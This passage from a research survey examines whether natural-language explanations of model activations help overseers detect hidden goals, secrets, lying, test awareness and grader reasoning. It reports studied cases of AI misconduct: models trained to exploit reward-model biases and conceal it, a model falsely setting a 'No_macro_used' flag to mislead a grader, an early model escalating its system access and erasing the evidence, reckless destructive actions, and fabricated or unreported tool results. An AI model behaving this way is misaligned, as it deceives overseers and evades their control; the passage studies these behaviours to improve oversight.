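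Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the lost information was present in the activations but didn't help the reconstructor enough to be kept. An explanation has a limited number of tokens, so as the verbalizer learns which phrases improve the reconstruction most, it may replace a remark about the period or the technique with, for example, a quotation from the passage. This would be the same trade-off as in reverse water-filling.

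Other scores hardly changed after the first 100 rounds, including one for whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The researchers think this may be because the activations contain little of the relevant information. That may be true of Qwen3-8B, although Denamganaï used probes to detect a hint's influence in the activations of two other models.

A short final phase of training that rewarded true claims made the explanations more accurate, but that reward isn't part of the reconstruction objective, and it required a judge who could see the source text. Without such a judge, developers need another measure to decide when to stop training. If they use FVE, they will keep the last version of the NLA, even when an auditor would have learned more about their question from the version at round 100.

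## Measuring what the text leaves out

Researchers can directly test whether an overseer could answer a safety question from an explanation, which reconstruction scores don't show. They can put the question to three readers, one with the activation, one with the explanation and one with the transcript, and compare how well they answer. If the reader with the activation does much better than the reader with the explanation, the explanation has probably lost information needed to answer the question. If the reader with the transcript also does better than the reader with the explanation, the overseer may learn more from the conversation than from the explanation.

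### Three readers and one question

The comparison needs conversations for which researchers already know the answer, Y. For each one they save an activation, an explanation of it, and the transcript up to the same token. They train a reader on each kind of evidence, using some of the conversations, and ask it for probabilities on the rest. The score is the log loss, the reader's average surprise at the true answer:

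$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(Y\mid X)\big]$$

X is the evidence and q is the probability the reader gives. On a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, a reader with no evidence should answer 50%, which gives a loss of one bit.

Suppose the question is whether the model is hiding an error. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Log loss | Information extracted |
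|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| Activation | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Explanation | 0.95 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Transcript | 0.90 bits | 0.10 bits |

The usable residual is 0.95 − 0.47 = 0.48 bits. For scale, a reader that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.47 bits, while one that is always 63% confident and right 63% of the time has a loss of 0.95 bits.

The 0.48 bits are an estimate of the residual information, and the true figure could be higher or lower. Each loss is the sum of two parts:

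$$\text{loss} = H(Y\mid X) + \mathbb{E}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid X)\,\Vert\,q(Y\mid X)\big)$$

Each measured loss combines the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal reader, who knows the true probabilities p, with the loss from the actual reader's mistakes. Both losses are therefore too high by unknown amounts, and the difference between them can be too high or too low. If a better reader could lower the loss from the explanation from 0.95 to 0.60 bits, then 0.35 of the 0.48 bits were in the text and the first reader missed them. If a better probe could lower the loss from the activation from 0.47 to 0.20 bits, the text may have lost more than 0.48 bits. A single loss does give a lower bound on the information available, apart from sampling error. The activation must contain at least 0.53 bits about the hidden error, since no reader can extract information that isn't there.

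An overconfident monitor can also make a text look uninformative. A monitor that is right 63% of the time but always claims to be 90% sure has a loss of about 1.3 bits, which is worse than having no evidence. Researchers can avoid this by calibrating the monitor's probabilities on the training conversations.

A reader trained on labelled explanations could learn that a verbalizer uses the word "reporting" when the model is hiding an error. It would then score well on explanations that a person would misread. To measure what a person would learn from the explanations, researchers need a reader that interprets words in their ordinary sense.

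Most overseers will have the transcript, so they also need to know how much a monitor improves when it gets internal evidence as well. Denamganaï describes work by Avi Parrack and colleagues that measured deception probes this way. The internal evidence helped slightly, but it made the monitor worse on the one dataset where the transcript was enough to tell whether the model was being truthful.

### Picking the true account out of a lineup

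Denamganaï's own test compares the three kinds of evidence by ranking, which doesn't require calibrated probabilities. He used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, covering its topic, genre, and the user's and assistant's actions. The same model then edited each account to make rivals for two lineups. One lineup had up to eight rivals with one claim changed, and the other had up to eight with two claims changed. For example, one true account described a "reality-shifting adventure", and a rival described a time-traveling one.

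A rival account was included in its lineup only if its new words appeared nowhere in the conversation and a judge with the transcript picked the true account over it in both orders. Both orders were needed because the judge tended to pick the account it saw first, even when both were true.

A monitor's score is the share of rivals that it ranks below the true account, so guessing gives 0.5. But a monitor might do better than 0.5 without any useful evidence, because an edited sentence can sound slightly less natural than the original. Denamganaï therefore ran every monitor a second time with evidence from a different conversation. He called this second score the shuffled-evidence floor, and measured how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right evidence covered. A language model that read Qwen's explanations scored 0.615, with a floor of 0.563, so its gain was

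$$\frac{0.615-0.563}{1-0.563}=\frac{0.052}{0.437}\approx 12\%$$

Measured from 0.5 instead, the gain would have been 23%, nearly twice as much.

The middle columns of the table below show the gain on the lineups of altered accounts, first with the true account as written and then with a paraphrase of it. The last column is for an easier test, in which the alternatives were true accounts of other conversations.

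| Evidence and reader | Altered accounts | Altered accounts, true one paraphrased | Accounts of other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, language model | 99.7% | 91.8% | 94.7% |
| Qwen explanation, language model | 12.0% | 12.5% | 73.3% |
| Gemma explanation, language model | 26% | 25% | 77% |
| Qwen activation, linear probe | 17.3% | 4.9% (not significant) | 73.6% |

The explanations were good enough to identify a conversation, but they rarely had the details needed to rule out a similar but false account. Denamganaï expected this because reconstruction training rewards a text for matching its own activation, but not for excluding such accounts.

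The probe's result makes it harder to say where the details were lost. If the activation had contained them and the verbalizer had dropped them, a good method for reading the activation should have done far better than 17%. The probe was general-purpose, trained to predict a numerical summary of the transcript. The exact summary would have given a gain of 81%, so the difficulty was in recovering it from the activation. Either the single activation, taken near the end of the conversation, didn't contain the details, or a linear probe couldn't extract them. The test therefore shows a large loss between the transcript and the explanation, but not how much of it occurred before the verbalizer generated any text.

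The floor isn't a perfect control either, because evidence from another conversation can mislead a monitor and make the gain from the right evidence look too large. The transcript's near-perfect score also comes partly from the design, since a judge with the transcript had already removed the rivals it couldn't reject. Still, a much smaller model that only checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, so the facts at issue were evidently easy to find in the conversation. The same model gained nothing significant from the explanations.

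Other ways of turning the activation into text did no better. For Gemma, the gain was 19% with an activation oracle's answers and 7% with the logit lens. The oracle received only the generic request "Describe this text." and might have done better with specific questions. When Denamganaï broke the oracle's answers and the NLA's explanations into short concepts, 71% of the oracle's concepts had no support in the NLA's explanation of the same activation, and 84% of the NLA's had none in the oracle's answer. Some of these unshared concepts were probably false, but the low overlap suggests that what a text leaves out depends heavily on the method that produced it.

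### Credit for what the verbalizer guessed

A poor reader can make an explanation seem to have lost more information than it did. Researchers can also make the opposite error and treat something the verbalizer guessed as information from the activation. If the verbalizer detects a country in the activation and names its currency from general knowledge, the answer may be correct even if the monitored model never represented the currency.

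*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that someone can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model or reading its input. The paper reports that many tests of verbalizers can be passed without privileged information.

The first experiment used factual questions from earlier papers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. One reader was a verbalizer trained to answer questions about activations, and another used the untrained patching method. The control was an ordinary copy of the same model that was given the original text but no activations.

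| Model | Trained verbalizer | Patching | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

A score of 64% would have looked like good evidence that the verbalizer could read the model's mind, had the control not matched it.

A verbalizer could do this by text inversion, that is, by recovering the input from the activations and then answering from the recovered input. Li and colleagues tested whether that was feasible. They trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations at layer 15, then gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the inverter had the activations at every token, Llama's average accuracy was again 64%. With only one activation, the reconstructions were much worse, but Llama still matched patching on about half the tasks.

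The training objective for NLAs rewards full inversion, although reading one activation at a time makes it harder. In an experiment in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, an NLA given activations from 12 consecutive tokens produced explanations that contained, on average, a run of 11.2 tokens copied exactly from the input, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 input tokens, without an explanation, explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for the full NLA. So a text can score quite well on reconstruction by repeating words the overseer already has. According to Denamganaï, Audrey Anurin reached a similar conclusion about the NLAs released for open models, attributing much of their reconstruction quality to "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt".

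To separate what each model knew, Li and colleagues taught the monitored model about invented people whom the verbalizer had never encountered. In one version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotype suggested by their name. The trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, while the text-only control, which saw only the name, was right 36% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the monitored model had learned. With made-up names and made-up attributes, the verbalizer got nothing right in any of six categories.

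Another experiment reversed the setup, so that the verbalizer had learned the facts about the made-up people and the monitored model hadn't. A faithful description would have contained none of these facts, yet the trained verbalizer gave the "correct" favorite food 45% of the time. Each category had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses may explain part of this, but probably not most of it.

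These results don't show that verbalizers can never reach privileged information. Denamganaï points out that Karvonen and colleagues found activation oracles could recover secrets a model had learned through fine-tuning, even when its conversations never mentioned them. Li and colleagues also used only models with about 8 billion parameters.

A cleaner experiment would hold the transcript fixed and change only the model's internal state. Denamganaï suggests doing this by adding a vector to the model's activations to push it toward a different persona. A reader with only the transcript could then only guess at the state, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the activations. Researchers would need separate evidence, such as what the model writes next, that the vector had produced the intended state.

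### When explanations beat the original text

A weakness of a text-only control is that its result depends on how good the reader is. Bazzani and Mossing showed this with three tests, in which Qwen3-8B had to date prose to one of three periods, judge the age group of a blog post's author, and judge the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed documents that stated or directly implied the answer, then asked each question in 32 wordings, giving Qwen either the document or explanations of its own activations on that document. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording.

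The document already contained the information, so the explanations only made it easier for Qwen to use. Bazzani and Mossing call this latent knowledge. Inferring something about who wrote a text helps a model predict the next word, so training on prediction encourages that inference, but nobody trained the model to report it.

A less interesting explanation is that the verbalizer made the inference itself from other clues in the activation. Its own training might have made it better than Qwen at putting a writer's background into words. In the explanation condition, Qwen also read eight explanations from each of four to eight positions per document. Having 32 to 64 attempts at describing the same writer could have averaged out many errors. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

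Most of the advantage disappears when a stronger model reads the text. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the documents, answered these questions much more accurately than Qwen. An overseer of a small model could therefore skip the explanations and give the text to a larger model. This isn't possible when the monitored model is the most capable one available, which is probably when latent knowledge would matter most to an overseer.

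### What survives in the output scores

Some information missing from the text may be recoverable without access to activations, from the model's logits, which are the scores it gives to possible next tokens. Fedzechkina and colleagues tested how much the logits reveal about an image when the model only has to say whether a certain object is in it. They trained linear probes on the final logits of the most likely tokens and compared them with probes on the residual stream. The results below are for Qwen3-VL-8B on pictures of geometric shapes.

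| Evidence | Color of the object asked about | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 12% correct | 2.00 |
| Scores of the top two tokens | 14% | 1.78 |
| Scores of about 30 to 40 tokens | 84% | 1.51 |
| Scores of 15 times as many tokens | 85% | 0.84 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 0.60 |

The top two scores, for "yes" and "no", revealed little beyond the answer and whatever might change it, such as noise in the image. With a few dozen scores, probes could recover the object's color almost as well as they could from the residual stream. The question sometimes mentioned the color, but the probes could also recover attributes it didn't mention. Information about the background took many more scores to recover, and some of it was missing from the scores.

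The researchers also used the tuned lens to track only the "yes" and "no" scores through every layer. These scores revealed about as much as the same number of scores from the final layer, which are far easier to get. Some companies let customers see the top 20 scores for each token. When Fedzechkina and colleagues hid the rest, accuracy on the object's color fell to between 37% and 48%, which is still well above chance.

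These scores are exact numbers, and the probes had labelled examples of each attribute. In Denamganaï's lineup test, the logit lens provided a ranked list of 30 tokens without their scores, which gave a language model almost no help. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but small changes in a token's score can carry information without changing its rank. Converting a state into words discards these changes, even when the words are accurate.

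### Putting the reconstruction back into the model

Comparing readers works only for questions with known answers, but another test doesn't require them. Researchers can replace the activation with the vector rebuilt from its explanation, let the model keep running, and see whether it behaves differently. This is possible because the reconstructor's last step is a learned map that, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes, moves its vector into the region where the model's own activations lie. NLA training ignores the vector's length, so researchers would have to restore it before making the replacement.

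One way to score the result is to let D(v) stand for the KL divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and its probabilities when v replaces h. With ĥ for the reconstruction and h̄ for the average activation, the share of behavior preserved is

$$1-\frac{D(\hat h)}{D(\bar h)}$$

The substitution score equals 1 if replacing the activation makes no difference to the model's behavior and 0 if the replacement does no better than the average activation. FVE has the same form but measures distance between vectors instead of changes in behavior. In the toy activation with components for topic, tone and concealment, the best three-bit code had an FVE of 0.89 and always set concealment to zero. If that component determined whether the model admitted its error, the substitution would change the model's answer, and the test would reveal a loss that lowered FVE only slightly.

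The test can also miss losses. Later tokens draw on activations at many positions, so replacing one activation may change little even if its explanation omitted something important. Researchers could replace the activations at many tokens, though each would need its own explanation. They could also let the model write a full reply, since the effect may not show up in the next token.

Researchers can run a related check on the reader instead of the model. Gong and colleagues rank candidate phrases by how well they fit an activation, then keep the same candidates and swap in a different activation. If the ranking stays the same, it reflects the candidates and provides little information about the model's state.

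Denamganaï's proof about swapped words implies that substitution can't show whether an NLA uses words correctly. The model receives only the reconstructed vector, so an NLA that consistently swapped "reporting" and "hiding" would score the same as one that used both correctly.

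## Goals, secrets and awareness of being tested

Nobody knows for certain what goals and beliefs an ordinary production model has, so researchers have tested explanations of them in two ways. Some train a goal or a secret into a model and check whether explanations reveal it. Others study a model as it is and look for separate evidence that supports the explanations.

### A model trained to exploit its reward model

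During training, a reward model scores another model's answers, and errors in those scores can teach that model bad habits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit such errors. Anthropic first trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as preferring recipes with chocolate, but others were dangerous, such as disfavoring answers that tell users to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

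The auditor was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which didn't know about the earlier research on the model it was auditing. It could always talk to that model. Depending on the condition, it could also search the training data, use an NLA, or use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks an activation into a weighted sum of features from a fixed list. To win, the auditor had to do more than find odd habits; it had to establish in its report that the model knew of its reward model's biases as a documented phenomenon.

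According to Anthropic, auditors without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the reply, and found explanations that mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea that connected them.

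In earlier work, auditors with an SAE had succeeded only when its training data included the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text. But the NLA's two halves started as copies of the altered model, as they would in a real audit, so the verbalizer's own weights contained knowledge of the invented paper. Some explanations named the Oxford study even when the prompt was a general question such as "What is your hidden goal?" Li and colleagues found that a verbalizer can report facts that only it has learned, so these explanations could have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

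The activation probably mattered too, because the explanations differed by layer. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model had presumably learned the documents just as well, yet they mentioned the habits but not the reason for them. Earlier research had also found a feature for reward-model bias near the midpoint and none at later layers.

Most of the audits failed even with an NLA, and explanations didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that auditors found. They also didn't help auditors who could search only the first-stage training data, where a query such as "reward model" found the planted documents almost immediately. Auditors who could search all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages, and the NLA did help them.

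The win rates also depend on how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues graded the reports. They added a clause to an existing rubric so that evidence from the model's internals would count alongside evidence from training data. The change is reasonable, but it favors tools that read internals. A motive the model has read about in many documents may also be easier to put into words than one that develops gradually in ordinary training.

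### Secret words

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, avoided the problem of a verbalizer that has already learned the secret in training. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models to hint at a word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then used the NLAs that Anthropic had released for the original models, without retraining them on the altered models.

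| Model | Explanations naming the secret word | Same, in the shared prompt text | Another version's word, in the shared prompt text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.8% | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.8% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The last two columns cover only the part of the conversation that was identical for all three versions of a model. No prompt contained any of the three words, so the verbalizer couldn't have found the right one by reconstructing the input. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can contain information the transcript lacks.

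A single explanation from a random position would still miss the word 73% to 86% of the time. Reading a random 5% of positions, or three or four per conversation, found the word in only 59% as many conversations as reading every position did. In Llama, the word was easier to find while the model was reading the user's message (21% of positions) than while it was replying (15%). *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a similar experiment on Qwen3-8B, in which explanations named the word far more often at the start of the model's turn than anywhere else. For six of the words, activations from early layers also worked better than those from layer 24, even though the NLA was trained only on layer 24. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't know in advance which positions and layers to read.

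The auditor would also have to recognize the word as a secret. At one position, the explanation for the "moon" version of Gemma-3-12B described a quiz with trivia about "the moon/planet", and the explanation for the "ship" version described word associations for "ship". Both excerpts contain the secret word, but neither indicates that the model is hiding it.

Torrielli and colleagues looked for signs of concealment more directly with Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. A judge read each explanation alone and decided whether it indicated that the model was lying, concealing something or stating something it didn't believe.

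| Model | Positions in lying replies with such an explanation | Positions in honest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.5% | 0.6% |

The explanations did distinguish lies from honest replies, but fewer than 5% of those from lying replies mentioned deception. For Llama, about 86% of all the explanations that mentioned it came from conversations in which the system prompt had told the model to lie, and two-thirds came from positions in a system message. Many of these explanations may therefore have been describing an instruction in the text. The secret words were much easier to find than a model's dishonesty.

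### Suspecting a test

Developers test models in staged scenarios, and a model that recognizes one may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't written down by reading natural-language explanations of its internal states.

They chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated an explanation at each token, and had a grading model judge whether each explanation referred to a test. They flagged a transcript if at least one explanation did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

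By this measure, the rate of awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and 16% on a test for destructive actions while coding. The rate was less than 1% on real conversations from claude.ai. Among transcripts of Anthropic employees using the coding tool Claude Code, 2 of 50 showed awareness, and in both the user was designing an evaluation. With so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation with a rate just above 5% may not differ from ordinary coding.

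Some explanations counted as showing that the model suspected a test are weaker evidence than others. In the blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one run, the model chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but an explanation described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". On SWE-bench, the grading model also counted "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognize where a problem came from without concluding that it was being tested.

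Nobody can observe whether Opus 4.6 really believed it was being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure responded to three changes that should affect that belief. One was the difference between evaluations and real use. Another was adding or subtracting a vector, which they computed as the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt. Adding the vector to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. The verbalizer reads the same activations, so it might only have been describing the vector the researchers had added. But on three evaluations from an earlier audit, subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the measure and the model's own written remarks about being tested, so the vector was affecting the model's behavior as well as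 the verbalizer's explanations.

For the third change, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just tested a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise. A verbalizer that only described the text's format would also have responded to this change and to the difference between evaluations and real use. The steering result is harder to explain that way, so the three results together support the method better than any one alone.

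The blackmail test showed that explanations can also miss awareness that the model states openly. The measure was lower than the rate at which Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling explains part of this gap, because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short remark. But the NLA's explanations at tokens right next to the remark didn't mention a test either.

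Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspects a test in 20% of conversations. The score depends heavily on the number of tokens read per transcript, which was set at 50. If explanations were independent, only about 0.35% of them would need to be positive to produce a transcript rate of 16%, and reading 100 tokens per transcript would raise that rate to 29%.

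Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) reports using vectors like the one used for steering as simple probes for evaluation awareness. The probes still scored tests built from real coding sessions higher on average than real sessions, although about 30% of the tests scored no higher than the typical real session. When researchers suppressed the vectors in 200 scenarios, the model became moderately more likely to deceive users, leave out important information and cooperate with misuse. Unrelated control vectors had a similar but smaller effect, and all the interventions made the model's writing worse, so awareness of being tested may improve its behavior only modestly. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model wrote about being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

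### Reasoning about the grader

A model in training may also form beliefs about whoever will score its work. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the explanations described this line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about grading. The script is enough to prove that the line was false, but only the explanations indicate why the model added it. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason for such a line.

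In another case, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. Again, the actions are on record, but the purpose comes from the NLA explanations, which presented the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection, according to *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a motive directly in a simpler setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations mentioned it and suggested that the model suspected a test. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations for the formula's last character and used the edit to steer the model, as they had with the rabbit couplet.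 This produced odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did.

This is stronger evidence than the rabbit experiment in one respect. The edited explanation in that experiment contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word. Here, the edit changed the value of even numbers, and the model switched to odd ones. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

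Anthropic has since looked for the same kind of reasoning on a much larger scale, sampling tens of thousands of episodes from the reinforcement learning of Opus 4.8 and generating explanations at 50 random tokens in each. In about 5% of the episodes, a classifier found signs of reasoning about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one. In 0.5% of all episodes, a second classifier judged that the model was trying to game the grader, though this figure includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading.

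The 5% could be too low because the explanations covered so few tokens, or too high because the classifiers make mistakes and one false explanation among 50 could flag an episode. Anthropic says other early experiments give it some confidence that this awareness isn't an artifact of the NLA, but it doesn't trust the exact rates. It still concludes that written reasoning alone may not be enough to monitor a model for awareness of graders.

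Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that grader awareness increased during training and was lower in real use. Interpretability analyses also indicated that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal while aware that the actions were transgressive.

### Errors and inventions that the model doesn't report

When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the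 feature for the tool's 492. Anthropic also used attribution graphs, along with activation oracles and SAE features, in its wider safety assessment of Opus 4.6.

The graph supports the account of how the model reached 491, but not the explanations' references to deception. Because these references appeared only at the answer, the researchers take them as a sign that the model had noticed the discrepancy, rather than that it had planned to deceive. The system prompt makes the model's intent harder to judge, because it said users couldn't see tool outputs but also instructed the model to report results accurately. The model broke the second instruction, but neither the graph nor the explanations show whether it meant to mislead anyone.

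Fabrication is a clearer case of dishonesty, because the model makes up the answer itself. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks, such as checking a status or finding a citation, that were impossible because a tool was broken. They kept the conversations in which Qwen invented a result and didn't admit it, then had a judge check the explanations for signs that Qwen knew the result was false. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records" and "fake wallet audit results".

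These phrases were about equally likely anywhere in the invented passage, so reading several positions gives an auditor several chances to find one. But the scores varied so much between otherwise identical training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use this test to compare versions of the NLA. The researchers knew the results were false because the tool was broken, but they had no separate evidence that Qwen knew this. A word such as "mock" could also mean that the records looked like test data, because they were part of an artificial task.

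### Why persistent themes are easier to find

The best-supported finding about an ordinary model concerns a belief that lasted through whole conversations. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian or Arabic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five such conversations, each with a different language. In all five, the explanations referred to the language of the reply well before the model began to write it, and hardly ever referred to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the user had mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian began before that. The model also still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

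The explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, and they later found such examples. Checking the training data could easily have shown that they were wrong, so finding the predicted error is much stronger support than another explanation with the same theme would have been.

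Beliefs like this are easier to find partly because auditors read explanations for only a sample of tokens. If a theme is readable at 20% of the tokens in a 2,000-token response, explanations of 50 random tokens will almost certainly include it. If a fact is readable at only one token, the chance is 2.5%. The problem is worse in long conversations, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Repetition also helps an auditor separate a theme from the many false details in explanations, although a verbalizer can repeat its mistakes.

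The subject of a belief seems to matter as well as how long it lasts. Ordinary text discusses Russian, the moon and reward-model bias, and naming such a topic probably helps the reconstructor a lot. A lie can last just as long, but whether a statement is a lie depends on how it compares with what the model believes, and an honest reply and a lie on the same topic may differ in little else. This may be why so few explanations from the lying replies in Liars' Bench mentioned deception. If so, explanations are more likely to show an auditor what a model is thinking about than whether it is being honest about it.

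## Uncertainty, and reasoning that never becomes words

An overseer may want to know both what a model is thinking about and how strongly it favors one possibility over another. An activation can represent degrees of that strength. A sentence can too, but it usually mentions only the leading possibility.

### One sentence for three answers

Suppose a model is working out which of three causes, A, B or C, is behind a software fault. If each cause has its own direction in the activation, the activation can hold all three at once, with a weight on each:

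$$h = 0.6\,a + 0.3\,b + 0.1\,c$$

If the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, a linear probe along each one recovers its weight exactly. Suppose also that the weights are calibrated probabilities, so that in cases like this one the cause is A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

A reader method summarizes the activation as "the model thinks the cause is A". The summary is true, but an overseer could easily take it to mean that the model assigns A a 95% probability and splits the remaining 5% equally among the other causes.

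| Cause | Weight in the activation | Overseer's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 35 points too high |
| B | 30% | 2.5% | 12 times too low |
| C | 10% | 2.5% | 4 times too low |

The overseer's average surprise at the true cause is 2.17 bits. Someone who had read nothing and gave each cause a third would average only 1.58 bits, so reading the sentence left the overseer worse off, even though it was true. An overseer given the model's own weights for the three causes would average 1.30 bits. One who somehow knew to read the sentence as "60% A" would come close to that, at 1.37 bits, but the same sentence would also fit a model 98% sure of A or only 40% sure.

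Lack of space doesn't explain the loss, because the three percentages would take only a dozen or so tokens. Reconstruction training doesn't fully explain it either. On the unit-length scale that NLAs use, a reconstruction along A alone has a squared error of 0.23, and adding B at half the weight of A cuts this to 0.02. Mentioning B would therefore increase the verbalizer's reward, unlike mentioning extra information that leaves the average activation unchanged. Mentioning C as well would add almost nothing to the reward.

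Hedging words are a poor substitute for the weights a model gives to different possibilities, because training can add hedges for reasons unrelated to the model's uncertainty. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarding true claims throughout training, instead of only in a short final phase, made the explanations vague and full of hedges. A vague claim is harder for a judge to mark as false, so a verbalizer trained with this reward may write "possibly B" whether or not the monitored model is uncertain.

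### Confidence in activations and confidence in words

Models seem to hold graded information about whether they are right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had models answer each question 50 times to measure how often they got it right. They trained a linear probe to predict this rate from an activation taken before the answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the actual rate.

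A second probe predicted the confidence that the model would state in words. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the first probe's, with a cosine below 0.04, which is about what two random directions in a space of that size would have. When the model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the direction for high stated confidence pointed partly away from the direction for high accuracy, with a cosine of −0.63 at one layer. Miao and Ungar corrected much of this mismatch by reading the internal estimate and steering the stated number to match it, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

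In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to tell right from wrong solutions to math problems. They scored each by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong solution as more doubtful than a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On solutions written by Qwen2.5-3B, a linear probe scored 0.95, agreement among five repeated solutions scored 0.82, and the model's stated confidence scored 0.67. The model gave its wrong solutions an average confidence of 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 for the right ones.

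After the first reasoning step, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that read the text of that step scored 0.59. Yuan and colleagues call this gap concealment, but their text classifier only used how often words occurred, and a language model might have found more in the same text. Some of the probe's success also comes from recognizing hard problems. When it picked the best of twelve solutions to a single problem, it was right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for choosing the most common answer.

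*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in all three of its subject areas. Confidence was easiest to read from the intermediate layers, and the probes were often less well calibrated in the final ones. A reader method that takes its activation from a late layer may therefore start with a weaker signal.

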